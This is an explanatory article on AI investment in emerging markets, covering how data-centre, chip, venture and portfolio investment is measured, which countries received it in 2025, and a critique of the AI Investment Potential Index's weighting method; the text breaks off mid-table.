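# Why some emerging markets attract AI investment and others do not

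## What counts as AI investment, and what is an emerging market?

AI investment is money that companies, funds and governments put into artificial intelligence. It pays for data centres that train and run AI systems, stakes in the companies that develop them, factories that make the chips and servers, and listed shares in such firms. An emerging market is, loosely, an economy that is no longer among the poorest but is not among the richest, though several economies with that label are now rich. Data centres now make up a large share of world investment totals. According to the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, they accounted for most of the 2025 growth in the value of cross-border projects, while most other sectors shrank.

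*Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets* (Graf, Nedayvoda and Smeets, 2026), a handbook from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, reports that most AI development and most of its supply chain are in a few high-income economies, even though firms and individuals everywhere are adopting the tools. Some emerging markets attract some of the remaining investment, and others get almost none. The reasons differ between data centres and start-ups, so the type of investment matters.

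### Four kinds of money

**Data centres.** The investors are hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that run very large cloud data centres worldwide), specialist operators that rent space to them, and infrastructure or state-owned funds. According to UNCTAD, funds announced the two largest foreign data-centre projects in developed economies in 2025, both in France: $43 billion from MGX of the United Arab Emirates and $16 billion from Brookfield of Canada. The building and its grid connection last for decades, but the chips go out of date in roughly five years, so the owner must repeatedly decide whether to reinvest in the same site. These investors want plentiful electricity, cooling, data cables, permission to import chips, and some confidence that the government in fifteen years will honour the agreed terms.

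The buyers of **stakes in AI companies** are mostly venture capital funds, which put money into young private companies in return for part-ownership, together with large technology firms and some public development lenders. A venture fund typically runs for about ten years and has to sell its stakes before it closes. It looks for good engineers, paying customers, courts that protect minority shareholders, and a chance to sell its stake through an acquisition or a stock-market listing. A start-up can get some of this abroad by registering in Delaware or Singapore while keeping its staff at home. The definition of an AI company is unclear. Graf and colleagues include "vertical AI", meaning specialised systems for a single industry, and under that definition a lender that scores loans by machine learning might qualify.

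**Hardware factories.** The investors are chipmakers and the contract manufacturers that assemble servers. The largest foreign project announced in a developed economy in 2025 was the $100 billion chip investment that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company pledged in the United States. A plant for advanced chips takes years to build and many more to repay its cost, whereas a server assembler can move its lines fairly quickly. Both kinds of company need nearby suppliers, trained technicians, reliable ports and low tariffs in the countries that buy the output, but they depend little on local demand for AI.

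Investors in **listed shares**, such as pension funds, index funds, hedge funds and private savers, can sell within seconds, though many hold for years. Economists call these purchases portfolio investment, because they give no control over the company. The money usually goes to whoever sold the shares, so the company gains only when it issues new ones or when a higher share price makes its next fundraising cheaper. Buyers want a busy market, honest disclosure and a currency they can convert back. Many of them never decided to invest in AI, because they simply bought a fund that tracks an index. According to *Taiwan at the top* (2026) by MSCI, one of the main compilers of share indices, Taiwan overtook China as the largest country in MSCI's emerging-markets index, with 24.8% against 23.1% at the end of April 2026. Taiwanese semiconductor firms alone made up 16.2%, so a saver who put $100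 into a fund tracking that index bought about $16 of their shares.

### How the money is counted

Central banks and statistical offices record foreign direct investment (FDI) as part of the balance of payments, the account of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. FDI is cross-border investment that gives the investor lasting control or influence, which by convention means at least 10% of the votes. It consists of the share capital a foreign owner puts in, the profits it leaves in the business, and loans between parent and subsidiary. Statisticians subtract withdrawals, so a year's figure can be negative. If a foreign venture fund buys 8% of an Indian start-up, they count the money as portfolio investment instead.

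FDI therefore measures finance between related companies and is only loosely tied to construction. Russia's inflows rose from about $2 billion in 2024 to $25 billion in 2025 with hardly any new projects. UNCTAD thinks the likely cause was profits that foreign owners could not take home, along with corporate restructuring. Money passing through financial centres on its way elsewhere also inflates the totals. First estimates can also change considerably. In January 2026, UNCTAD's *Global Investment Trends Monitor* (2026) put the growth of world FDI in 2025 at 14%, and the full report later that year put it at 6%.

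Data on greenfield projects, meaning new facilities built by foreign investors, come from fDi Markets, a Financial Times database that collects announcements and estimates the spending they imply. The full estimate counts toward the year of the announcement. LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent company, supplies the figures for international project finance, which covers large projects with several investors and a heavy share of debt. Only part of this finance ever becomes FDI. The sector labels "data centres" and "semiconductors" don't isolate AI investment, since they also include ordinary web-hosting sites and factories for car chips.

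For stakes in private companies, researchers rely on commercial deal databases such as PitchBook and Crunchbase, which collect funding rounds from press releases, filings and investors. The databases' totals combine domestic and foreign money and omit deals of undisclosed size. They also depend on which country the database assigns to a company that is registered in one country and has its engineers in another.

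A hypothetical project shows how much the measures can differ. A foreign company announces a $1,000 million data-centre campus in two equal halves. It builds the first half over two years and shelves the second. Banks unconnected to the company lend $300 million of the $500 million cost, the company puts in $150 million, and a local pension fund adds $50 million. In the third year the centre earns $40 million and pays no dividend.

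| Measure ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield announcement | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Project-finance deal | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Money spent on the site | 200 | 300 | 0 | 500 |
| Recorded FDI | 60 | 90 | 30 | 180 |

The bank loans don't count as FDI even if the banks are foreign, because the lenders have no control over the business. The pension fund's money doesn't count either, because it never crosses a border. The $30 million in year 3 is the parent's three-quarters share of the profit, which statisticians treat as new investment although no cash arrived. Adding the top two rows gives $1,500 million, three times what the building cost. If the parent sends its $150 million through a holding company in Singapore, Singapore also reports an inflow.

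In 2025, foreign investors announced more than $90 billion of greenfield projects in France, but recorded FDI was $22 billion, almost half the previous year's figure. The MGX and Brookfield campuses alone came to nearly three times the recorded inflow. The gap does not prove the announcements were empty, since the spending would be spread over many years and much of it may come from lenders. But a ranking of countries by announcements measures something different from a ranking by FDI.

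### No agreed list of emerging markets

Organisations classify economies as rich or emerging for their own purposes, and they disagree about some of the places that matter most to AI.

| Economy | UNCTAD's *Country classification* | World Bank | IMF's *World Economic Outlook Database* (2025) | MSCI (2026) | FTSE Russell's *FTSE Classification of Equity Markets* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Developed | High income | Advanced | Emerging | Developed |
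| Taiwan | Developing | High income | Advanced | Emerging | Advanced emerging |
| Singapore | Developing | High income | Advanced | Developed | Developed |
| United Arab Emirates | Developing | High income | Emerging and developing | Emerging | Secondary emerging |

The United Nations grouping, which UNCTAD follows, largely keeps a regional division from earlier decades, on the understanding that each state decides whether it counts as developed. Singapore remains in the developing group, though it is far richer per person than South Korea, which is in the developed group.

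The World Bank groups economies only by income per person and does not call any group "emerging." Its current threshold for high income is $14,375 a year, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). All four economies in the table were classed as high income in the previous year's list, and the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that no country moved down in the July 2026 update. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) acknowledges that its classification follows no strict criteria. The Bank for International Settlements, which provides banking services to central banks, nonetheless bases its country groupings on the IMF's.

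Index firms look instead at whether a foreign fund can buy and sell easily. MSCI applies an income test only for developed status, which requires income 25% above the World Bank's high-income line for three consecutive years. Its other tests are a minimum number of large, actively traded companies and openness to foreign investors. South Korea easily passes the income test, but MSCI kept it in the emerging group in June 2026 because investors still cannot take delivery of the won outside the country, overnight currency trading is thin, and other procedures remain awkward. FTSE Russell, the rival index firm, classifies South Korea as developed, so a fund that follows MSCI's emerging-markets index holds the country's memory-chip makers and one that follows FTSE Russell's does not.

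Status also changes for reasons that have little to do with national wealth. FTSE Russell (2026) confirmed that Vietnam would move up one tier, from frontier to emerging, in September 2026, after Vietnamese authorities eased the rules on paying for trades in advance. MSCI warned in June that Indonesia could fall to frontier if it did not make share ownership more transparent.

Here, an emerging market is any economy that the UN classes as developing or that the main index firms class as emerging. All four economies in the table qualify, South Korea through MSCI and Singapore through the UN. This broad definition includes the places where AI money has gone, but a few economies can dominate the totals. Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took more than a third of all FDI into developing economies in 2025, according to UNCTAD. Inflows to developing economies as a whole rose by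 2% that year, while those to lower-middle-income countries fell by 5%. A total for emerging markets can therefore hide a fall in investment in the countries where most of their people live.

### Why capital stays away, and what investors come for

Robert Lucas's 1990 paper *Why Doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?* starts from the textbook theory that an extra machine adds more output where machines are scarce. Suppose output per worker, y, depends on capital per worker, k, through y = Ak^β, with the same technology A everywhere. The return on an extra unit of capital is then proportional to y^((β−1)/β). Lucas set β at 0.4, which makes the exponent −1.5, and took American output per worker to be about fifteen times India's. The return in India would then be 15^1.5, or about 58, times the American return. With a gap that large, hardly anyone would invest in the United States.

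Since investors did, Lucas concluded that an assumption was wrong. He first adjusted for differences in skills. If one American worker did the work of five Indians, the income gap per effective worker shrank to a factor of three, and the predicted return on capital in India fell to about five times the American level. Adding the benefit that skilled workers bring to one another removed nearly all of the remaining gap in returns. He also considered political risk, the fear that a government will not enforce contracts with foreigners, but doubted that it explained enough, because capital had not poured into colonies where European courts enforced such contracts. Economists still disagree about how much each explanation matters. The puzzle, called the Lucas paradox, has lasted. In 2025 low-income countries received about $20 billion of the world's $1.6 trillion of FDI. AI makes the puzzle starker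 because an identical chip can run in Nairobi or Virginia, so any difference in return has to come from the conditions around the chip.

The British economist John Dunning sorted companies' motives for investing abroad into four types. Market seekers want local customers, as when a cloud company builds in India to serve Indian banks. Resource seekers want something that is cheap there, such as electricity for training AI models whose users live elsewhere. Efficiency seekers spread production across borders to cut costs, which is the usual reason for a server plant in Mexico. Strategic-asset seekers buy what they cannot easily build, such as a start-up whose engineers have rare skills.

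One project can serve several motives. Dunning's scheme covers only direct investors, not buyers of listed shares. It helps predict what would make an investor leave. A company serving local banks will tolerate expensive power, up to a point, because its customers cannot move. A company that came for cheap power doesn't depend on local customers, so it may put its next building in another country if the electricity tariff rises.

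## Which emerging markets have received AI investment?

Brazil, India and South Korea attracted the most foreign investment in data centres among emerging markets in 2025, while Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia attracted considerably less. Singapore and Vietnam attracted the largest foreign chip factories in developing Asia, and Taiwan leads in investment in listed shares. Much of the rest of the developing world, including almost all of Africa, received small projects or none.

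### Data centres

UNCTAD's *Global FDI up 14% in 2025* (2026) put foreign data-centre announcements in 2025 at more than $270 billion, over a fifth of the value of all greenfield projects and $125 billion more than in 2024. International project finance for data centres grew by another $30 billion. After late announcements came in, UNCTAD's full annual report raised the preliminary estimate of the combined increase from $155 billion to $235 billion. Oil and gas had the next-largest increase, at $38 billion, while renewable energy and most manufacturing shrank.

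UNCTAD's ranking of host countries covers only January to September 2025. France led with $69 billion, followed by the United States with $29 billion and South Korea with $21 billion. Spain, Italy and Norway also made the top ten, as did four developing economies: Brazil ($10 billion), Thailand ($9 billion), India ($7 billion) and Malaysia ($4 billion). Those four received $30 billion of the top ten's $167 billion, or 18%. Adding South Korea, which MSCI classifies as emerging, raises the share to 31%.

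The ranking counts only foreign projects, so it greatly understates investment in countries where domestic companies spend heavily. The United States comes second to France because American companies build most of their data centres at home, and China is missing from the top ten for a similar reason. The ranking also excludes what Indian conglomerates and Gulf state companies build in their own countries.

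The nine-month ranking also misses most of the year's largest emerging-market announcements. UNCTAD's full-year project lists include these four:

| Investor | Host | Estimated cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (China), owner of TikTok | Brazil | 40.6 |
| Alphabet (United States), owner of Google | India | 14.5 |
| Stock Farm Road (United States) | South Korea | 10.0 |
| Microsoft (United States) | United Arab Emirates | 5.5 |

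ByteDance's project was the second-largest foreign data-centre announcement in the world that year, just behind the MGX campus in France, and Alphabet's was the fourth-largest. Rich countries received most of the investment in the nine-month figures, but two of the four largest projects of the full year went to countries that are emerging under every classification.

South-East Asia's investment was spread across several countries in smaller amounts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft concentrated their developing-Asia data centres in India, Malaysia and Indonesia, in that order. UNCTAD estimated in January that the total value of greenfield announcements in Thailand had doubled to $19 billion, and the $9 billion of data centres recorded by September would be nearly half of that. Malaysia's $4 billion probably understates its data-centre investment, because developers often pay for data centres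 through international project finance. Such finance in Malaysia doubled to $24 billion in 2025, though UNCTAD does not say how much of it was for data centres.

None of the ten largest greenfield projects that foreign investors announced in Africa in 2025 was a data centre. The smallest two were worth $1.1 billion each, so no foreign investor announced an African data centre costing much more than that. UNCTAD describes the continent's digital projects as smaller and more modular than those in rich countries. Foreign companies announced about $32 billion of information and communication projects in Africa between 2021 and 2025, less than ByteDance plans to spend in Brazil.

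The poorest countries receive even less. In 2025 foreign investors announced $123 billion of telecommunications and information-service projects, which include data centres, in developing economies. The least developed countries, a UN list of more than forty of the poorest, received $1.2 billion of it, about 1%. Poorer countries also receive a small share of investment in other industries that governments treat as strategic, such as chips and critical minerals. UNCTAD found that low-income and lower-middle-income countries together attracted barely 10% of those projects, compared with more than 20% in industries not treated as strategic. The 10% includes projects in India, a lower-middle-income country, so the share going to the other countries is smaller.

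### How far one project moves a total

Projects worth $1 billion or more made up 44% of the value of announced greenfield investment in 2025, twice their share in 2017. A single large project can reverse the investment trend in a country or region that attracts few of them.

Brazil is the clearest case. In January 2026, UNCTAD estimated that the value of greenfield announcements there had fallen by 20% in 2025, but its list of the year's largest projects did not yet include ByteDance's. UNCTAD's annual report, which includes the project, shows Brazil's total rising to about $69 billion. ByteDance accounts for 59% of that, and without it the total would be about $28 billion.

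The same project distorts the figures for the whole region. The annual report states that it made up 43% of greenfield investment in Latin America and the Caribbean, but the share is 34% by UNCTAD's own sector figures. Those figures add up to $119 billion, with $81 billion in services, $31 billion in manufacturing and $7 billion in extractive industries, and ByteDance's project accounts for $40.6 billion. For the share to be 43%, the regional total would have to be about $94 billion. That is the sum for Brazil, Mexico and Argentina alone, so the error may have come from an incomplete total.

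Taking the largest projects out of three of UNCTAD's totals gives a rough idea of how much rests on them.

| Greenfield announcements ($ billion) | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 without the largest data-centre projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean, all sectors | 171 | 119 | 78 (without ByteDance) |
| India, services | 46 | 47 | 33 (without Alphabet) |
| Developing economies, telecommunications and information services | 65 | 123 | 63 (without ByteDance, Alphabet and Microsoft) |

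Investment in digital infrastructure in developing economies (bottom row) nearly doubled by value, but three projects account for the entire increase. The number of projects rose only from 294 to 310, and a typical developing country saw little change.

The comparison is somewhat biased against 2025, because the 2024 totals still include their own large projects. These can make a big difference, as in Argentina, where announcements fell from about $37 billion in 2024 to $1.4 billion in 2025. Argentina's fall also shows that a country can be near the top of a regional list one year and almost absent the next, so a single year's ranking is weak evidence of lasting attractiveness unless many investors are behind it. Developing Asia's total depends less on any one project. The region's largest, Alphabet's $14.5 billion project, made up only about 4% of its $348 billion total.

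### Relative to the size of the economy

Big economies tend to attract big projects, so ranking countries by dollars invested favours India and Brazil. Dividing investment by GDP gives a better idea of how much it might matter to each country.

The nine-month ranking has no matching full-year country totals for data centres, so the table below gives a minimum for each country, which is the larger of its nine-month total and its largest single project of the year. Adding the two could count the same project twice, since the nine-month total may include its early phases. GDP figures are approximate.

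| Country | Minimum announced in 2025 ($ billion) | GDP ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Rank by dollars | Rank by share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 40.6 | 2,300 | 1.8% | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 21 | 1,900 | 1.1% | 2 | 3 |
| India | 14.5 | 4,100 | 0.4% | 3 | 6 |
| Thailand | 9 | 560 | 1.6% | 4 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.5 | 570 | 1.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 470 | 0.9% | 6 | 5 |

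As a share of GDP, India drops from third to last, and Thailand climbs from fourth to second. South Korea, the Emirates and Malaysia are so close that a modest revision could reorder them. Brazil stays first only because of ByteDance. Its share would be 0.4% using the nine-month figure of $10 billion, well below Thailand's and about half of Malaysia's. For comparison, France's $69 billion over nine months was about 2% of its GDP, a larger share than that of any country in the table.

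Small economies can rank high on this measure without appearing in any list of large projects. Foreign companies announced more than $540 million of telecommunications-related projects in Paraguay in 2025, which UNCTAD links to the country's cheap hydropower. That is about 1.1% of Paraguay's GDP of a little under $50 billion, roughly the same share as in South Korea. The comparison is loose because the category includes more than data centres. Still, a government in a small country might learn more from Paraguay than from India, which has larger projects but an economy more than eighty times the size.

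### Chip factories, AI companies and shares

Investment in chip factories is even more concentrated than investment in data centres. Foreign investors announced $138 billion of semiconductor projects worldwide in 2025, up from $125 billion in 2024 and $43 billion in 2023. These totals include chips that are not for AI. TSMC's pledge to invest in the United States made up $100 billion of the 2025 total. The largest projects in developing Asia were a $7 billion plant in Singapore by Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and a $4.5 billion plant in Vietnam by Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips. Together they make up about 8% of the world total, but each is worth roughly 1% of its host's GDP.

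Server assembly is harder to trace, because UNCTAD includes it in electronics. Announcements in electronics other than semiconductors fell by nearly 40% in 2025, to about $42 billion. In Mexico, where companies assemble servers for the American market, the value of projects in supply-chain-heavy manufacturing halved. In India, announcements across all manufacturing fell from about $65 billion to $27 billion. UNCTAD attributes much of the weakness to uncertainty over tariffs. AI servers may have done better than the rest of these broad categories, but the data-centre boom did not raise investment in electronics manufacturing as a whole.

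Greenfield figures leave out stakes in AI companies. The United States receives most of the world's private investment in these companies, and China has long been the largest recipient among emerging markets. UNCTAD's closest measure is cross-border private equity, in which funds buy stakes in unlisted companies, often mature ones. These deals reached nearly $200 billion in 2025. Developing economies received only a small share, which went mainly to technology and other fast-growing businesses. A high place in the data-centre ranking doesn't mean that a country's start-ups are doing well. ByteDance, for example, could build its whole campus in Brazil without investing in a Brazilian AI company.

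Foreign purchases of listed shares go to yet another set of countries. Taiwan and South Korea have large listed chipmakers whose shares foreign funds can buy, whereas Brazil's data centres will belong to an unlisted Chinese company. UNCTAD describes portfolio investment of every kind in the least developed countries as negligible.

### How much has been built?

Greenfield figures count announced projects, so they don't show how much capacity has been built. Some of the detail is clearly modelled. Eight of the ten largest projects in UNCTAD's January list have the same estimate of 3,000 jobs created, even though their costs range from $11 billion to $43 billion and they include chip plants, data centres and a metals complex. The cost estimates may be more accurate, but they are also for planned spending.

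Recorded FDI is a partial check on announced investment. Foreign companies announced about $185 billion of greenfield projects in India over 2024 and 2025, while FDI inflows totaled $66 billion. In Mexico, inflows exceeded announcements in 2025, at $41 billion compared with $24 billion. UNCTAD explains that inflows in Latin America consist largely of reinvested profits, and that firms in Mexico postponed or scaled back new capacity.

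Neither comparison gives a completion rate, because recorded FDI does not closely track construction and companies spend the money over many years. If ByteDance spread its $40.6 billion evenly over ten years, it would spend about $4 billion a year, roughly 5% of Brazil's 2025 inflows of $77 billion. The project could therefore be on schedule and barely show in the national statistics.

Electricity companies' records of the power connected at each site and customs data on imported servers would be better evidence than announcements. Until such data are available for many countries, a ranking by announcements is best read as a list of places where investors have expressed serious interest. UNCTAD reports that the 2026 conflict in the Middle East is leading investors to suspend, delay or cancel many projects in the region, with infrastructure among the most exposed. The Gulf's place in the table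 above is therefore uncertain.

### The first half of 2026

UNCTAD (2026) reported in October that the value of international investment rose in the first half of 2026 while the number of new projects kept falling. According to EconoTimes' summary of the agency's figures, *Developing Economies See 8% FDI Rise as Project Announcements Fall* (2026), FDI into developing economies was 8% above the average half-year of 2025. World FDI was up 37% on the same basis, and inflows to developed economies rose by more than 70%. If those rates apply to the totals in the annual report, developing economies received about $490 billion in the half-year, and their share of world FDI fell from 55% to about 44%.

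Announcements, which better indicate what companies will build next, were weaker. UNCTAD estimates that greenfield announcements are running 15% below 2025 worldwide and more than a fifth below in developing economies. It scaled up six to nine months of data to a full year, so the estimates could be badly wrong in a sector where a single late announcement can be worth $40 billion, as Brazil's was in 2025.

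The October figures cover every industry, so the fall does not prove that AI investment in emerging markets has dropped. But Xinhua's *World Investment Forum 2026 opens in Qatar amid global economic uncertainty* (2026) reported that projects in developing countries fell by more than 25% in sectors that UNCTAD considers critical to development, including energy and infrastructure. Data centres need new power stations and grid lines, so a country that cannot attract money for those will find it harder to attract data centres too.

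## Which national characteristics go with AI investment?

Countries that publish a lot of AI research and have effective governments, data-protection laws and large, well-connected populations tend to host more deals in AI companies. Those characteristics are much less useful for predicting where foreign companies build data centres.

Much of the evidence comes from the AI Investment Potential Index (AIIPI), in which the Agence française de développement (AFD), France's public development bank, scores 193 countries from 0 to 100. AFD's researchers took the index's weights from a statistical model of past AI deals, rather than weighting every indicator equally as other rankings often do. Readers can therefore treat the weights as a finding about what goes with investment, and test them.

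### From 18 indicators to one score

Taieb, Zanuso and colleagues (2026), in *AIIPI 2026*, sort the index's 18 indicators into six categories.

| Category | Weight | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Human and knowledge capital | 35.53% | AI research articles; schooling and literacy |
| Governance and institutions | 18.33% | Government effectiveness; political stability; citizens' political voice |
| Economic environment | 16.50% | Population; GDP per person; how complex the country's exports are and could become |
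| Statistics and data | 10.62% | Five measures of the national statistical system |
| Digital infrastructure | 9.95% | Mobile connectivity; telecommunications |
| AI and technology governance | 9.06% | Data protection; national AI strategy |

The research indicator counts AI articles published over the past decade by authors at organisations in the country. Government effectiveness is a World Bank measure of how people perceive public services, the civil service and the government's commitment to its own policies. The data protection indicator converts a classification by the French privacy regulator into a score: 0 for no specific law, 50 for a partially adequate one, and 100 for a full law or EU membership.

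The weights come from a procedure set out a year earlier in *AI Investment Potential Index 2025* (Addo, Melonio and colleagues, 2025). It begins by putting every indicator on a scale from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, so a country with the value X gets (X − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) × 100. If a few countries are enormous, this formula pushes almost all the others to the bottom. The first edition, *AI Investment Potential Index* (Addo, Melonio and colleagues, 2024), applied it to raw numbers, and a country of 41 million people scored 2.9 for population because India set the top of the scale. The 2025 edition took logarithms of the most lopsided indicators before applying the formula, which makes equal ratios count as equal steps. On a logarithmic scale the same country would score about 66.

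The team then chose to predict the number of AI deals in each country. A deal is a venture capital round, another private equity round, or a merger or acquisition, and it counts toward the country where the target company is located. The records come from the Country Activity Tracker, a Georgetown University database that takes its deals from Crunchbase.

Four models competed to predict that number from the indicators:

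- **Linear regression** multiplies each indicator by a fixed number and adds up the results.
- **Elastic net** does the same but shrinks the multipliers, which helps when indicators rise and fall together.
- **Random forest** averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts countries by a series of questions, such as whether they have more than a certain number of articles.
- **XGBoost** also uses trees, but builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

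The researchers compared the models by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, fitted each model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been left out once. The random forest did best, accounting for about 87% of the variation in the outcome (R² = 0.867).

The weights come from the forest. Each question in a tree reduces the prediction error, and the software credits that reduction to the indicator used in the question. It then averages each indicator's credit over the 500 trees and divides by the total for all indicators, so the weights sum to 100%. A country's score is the sum of its rescaled indicators, each multiplied by its weight. The 2026 edition uses newer data, mostly for 2024, but its weights are the same as in the 2025 edition.

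### What a point is worth

Take a hypothetical country with middling marks and no AI strategy.

| Indicator | Weight | Country's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research articles | 30.69% | 40 | 12.3 |
| Government effectiveness | 11.07% | 55 | 6.1 |
| Data protection | 6.80% | 100 | 6.8 |
| Mobile connectivity | 6.40% | 60 | 3.8 |
| Population | 5.98% | 65 | 3.9 |
| National AI strategy | 2.26% | 0 | 0.0 |
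| The other 12 indicators | 36.79% | 55 on average | 20.2 |
| **Total** | | | **53.1** |

The total is almost exactly the 2026 world average of 53. Ten more points on research would add 10 × 0.3069, or about 3.1 points. Going from no AI strategy to a full mark would add 2.3 points, the most a strategy can add.

Research looks like the better investment, but it is harder to improve than strategy. Article counts in the first edition ran from 4 to 575,258. The later editions must have used a logarithmic scale for them, because Japan could not otherwise have scored 86 in 2026 with a fraction of China's output. On such a scale with the same limits, a country gains ten points by multiplying its number of articles by about 3.3. The hypothetical country would have to go from roughly 460 articles in a decade to about 1,520, whereas a ministry can publish a strategy within a year.

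A country with neither a data-protection law nor an AI strategy could gain nine points by adopting both. To gain as much from research alone, it would need to publish about thirty times as many articles. Investors seem unlikely to value the law and the strategy that highly, so the points are not a reliable forecast of investment.

### Who scores high

The regional averages hardly moved between the last two editions.

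| Region | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 86 | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 67 | 67 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 55 | 55 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 53 | 52 |
| South Asia | 50 | 49 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 47 | 48 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 37 | 38 |

The regional averages appear to give each country equal weight, whatever its population. India scored 73.64 in 2025, according to The News' *Pakistan's AI potential stuck in third gear*, and has about three quarters of South Asia's population, so a population-weighted average would be far above 50. Pakistan scored 51.11, close to the regional average.

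The agency divides countries by score into four stages: emerging potential (below 26), consolidating potential (26 to 50), advanced potential (51 to 75) and global leaders (76 and above). More than 80% of countries fall into the middle two. The top twenty in Suan Digital's *Your next AI bet is a geography problem*, a web page that republishes the agency's 2026 scores, includes two economies that the IMF classes as emerging, China (77.1) and Poland (76.5). It also includes South Korea (83.6) and Singapore (80.7), which the IMF classes as advanced but which count as emerging markets in the broad sense used here. India came 28th.

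The third stage is very broad. In 2025 it included India, Brazil and Indonesia, but also South Africa (65.15) and Kenya (54.34), according to figures reproduced by the Tunisian website Noqta. By the end of that year, India and Brazil had attracted multibillion-dollar data-centre projects, but Kenya had not.

### How far to trust the weights

The 87% figure applies to the random forest, not the index. A forest can capture patterns such as research going with more deals only where government is reasonably effective, or extra connectivity no longer mattering beyond some level. The index loses these patterns because it keeps only the forest's importance figures. Those figures also don't show whether an indicator goes with more or fewer deals, so an indicator that went with fewer deals would still get a positive weight, and a high value would still raise the score. Addo and colleagues do not report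 how well the index itself predicts deals.

The forest's settings probably inflated the weight on research. Random forests normally choose each question from a random subset of the indicators, so that one strong indicator doesn't keep similar ones from being used. In this forest, tuning made all 19 indicators available for every question. Research output, population and wealth carry partly the same information, so the one with a slight edge tends to be picked repeatedly and is credited with predictive value that the others share.

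The weights have also changed a great deal. For the 2024 edition, Addo and colleagues published the results of several methods, including an entropy method that uses no investment data and gives more weight to indicators on which countries differ more.

| Weight (%) | Forest, 2024 | Elastic net, 2024 | Entropy, 2024 | Forest, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research articles | 13.0 | 45.0 | 36.3 | 30.7 |
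| Population | 20.3 | 23.5 | 34.5 | 6.0 |
| Mobile connectivity | 12.7 | 6.4 | – | 6.4 |
| National AI strategy | 0.2 | – | 10.4 | 2.3 |

A dash marks an unreported figure. The choice of the random forest in 2024 was also close. The forest had the lowest average error, but elastic net explained slightly more of the variation (77.3% against 76.2%), and linear regression did best on the measure that penalizes large errors most. The test group had about 40 countries, and a handful of countries have most of the deals, so the result could have depended on whether one of that handful was in the group.

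The 2024 paper's defence is that elastic net and the forest gave similar country scores despite their different weights. This supports the scores, but if very different weights produce similar scores, the weights can't show which characteristic matters most. Government effectiveness is the steadiest of the leading indicators, with a weight of 10.9% in the first forest and 11.1% in the second.

The scores have also been less stable across editions. According to Suan Digital, the United States gained 17.8 points between the 2024 and 2026 editions while Norway lost 8.9. These figures imply that Norway scored 88.6 in the first edition and the United States 69.9, even though the United States has long received more private AI investment than any other country. Neither country changed that much in two years, so the new weights and the logarithms must account for most of the movement in their scores.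 The United Arab Emirates led Asia in the first edition and was outside the world's top twenty in the third.

### Size, timing and cause

The research indicator and the number of deals are both totals, not per-person figures. Large, rich countries have more AI articles and more AI deals, so a model that predicts one total from the other may mainly reflect size. Dividing both by population would show whether research-heavy countries attract more deals than their size would suggest, but the agency has not published that version.

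The articles and the deals come from overlapping years, so the model also can't show which came first. Investment may well lead to research. When a foreign company buys a start-up and opens a laboratory, its staff publish, which raises the host country's article count. A thriving AI industry also funds university posts. And a government that runs schools well may also enforce contracts well, so that research and deals both rise without either causing the other.

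Taieb and colleagues nevertheless advise every country to make research a priority, citing China's decades of spending on it. They may be right, since universities train the engineers whom AI companies hire. But the weights only weakly support this advice. A better test would follow the same countries over time to see whether jumps in research tend to come before jumps in deals.

They recommend that countries in the lower two stages concentrate on telecommunications, AI strategies and data protection, and that those in the upper two concentrate on governance and more complex exports. They chose these priorities by comparing each indicator's average in one stage with its average in the next. But the indicators determine a country's stage, so the comparison shows how high scorers differ from low scorers, not what attracts investors. Telecommunications comes out as a priority for poorer countries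 even though its weight is only 3.55%.

### Counting deals instead of dollars

The index's weights are based on the number of deals, so a $500,000 round for a start-up in Lagos counts as much as a $5 billion round in San Francisco. This keeps one giant transaction from distorting a country's figure the way ByteDance's project distorted Brazil's greenfield total. But the index doesn't reflect the size of deals, which has become very uneven in AI.

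According to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), AI companies raised $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion in venture capital invested worldwide that year, or 61%, up from 30% in 2022. Firms in computing infrastructure and hosting raised $109.3 billion, or 42% of the AI total. These firms need far more capital than a typical software start-up, so a country that attracts a few of them could rank high in dollars invested but low in number of deals.

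Saudi Arabia may be an example. Fast Company Middle East, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, reports that the country ranks among the top ten global markets for private AI investment, but it does not have one of the twenty highest AIIPI scores. The two rankings needn't contradict each other, since the first is based on money and the second on conditions that have gone with many deals.

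### Scores against data-centre money

A company that builds its own data centre doesn't buy a stake in another company, so the project isn't included in the deal count. The index also has no indicator for spare electricity grid capacity, access to advanced chips or the tax a project would pay. There is little reason to expect it to predict data-centre investment, but the comparison is still useful because governments and journalists use the index as a general measure of AI attractiveness.

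The 2025 edition included one electricity indicator, the percentage of the population with access to power. The 2026 edition doesn't list it, but this changed no scores because the forest had already given it a weight of zero. AFD's *How can we ensure equitable technological development in the age of AI* (2024, updated January 2026) still names it among the key indicators. The zero weight is unsurprising, since more than half of all countries had full marks in the first edition's data and the indicator couldn't distinguish between them. A developer needs to know whether the grid can deliver 100 megawatts to one site by an agreed date, and a country where every home has electricity may still be unable to do that.

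The 2026 scores use mostly 2024 data, so they describe countries just before the data-centre announcements of 2025. The table lists them next to the value of foreign projects UNCTAD counted from January to September 2025.

| Country | AIIPI 2026 | World rank | Foreign data-centre announcements ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Japan | 86.1 | 2 | Outside the top ten |
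| United Kingdom | 84.0 | 3 | Outside the top ten |
| Germany | 84.0 | 4 | Outside the top ten |
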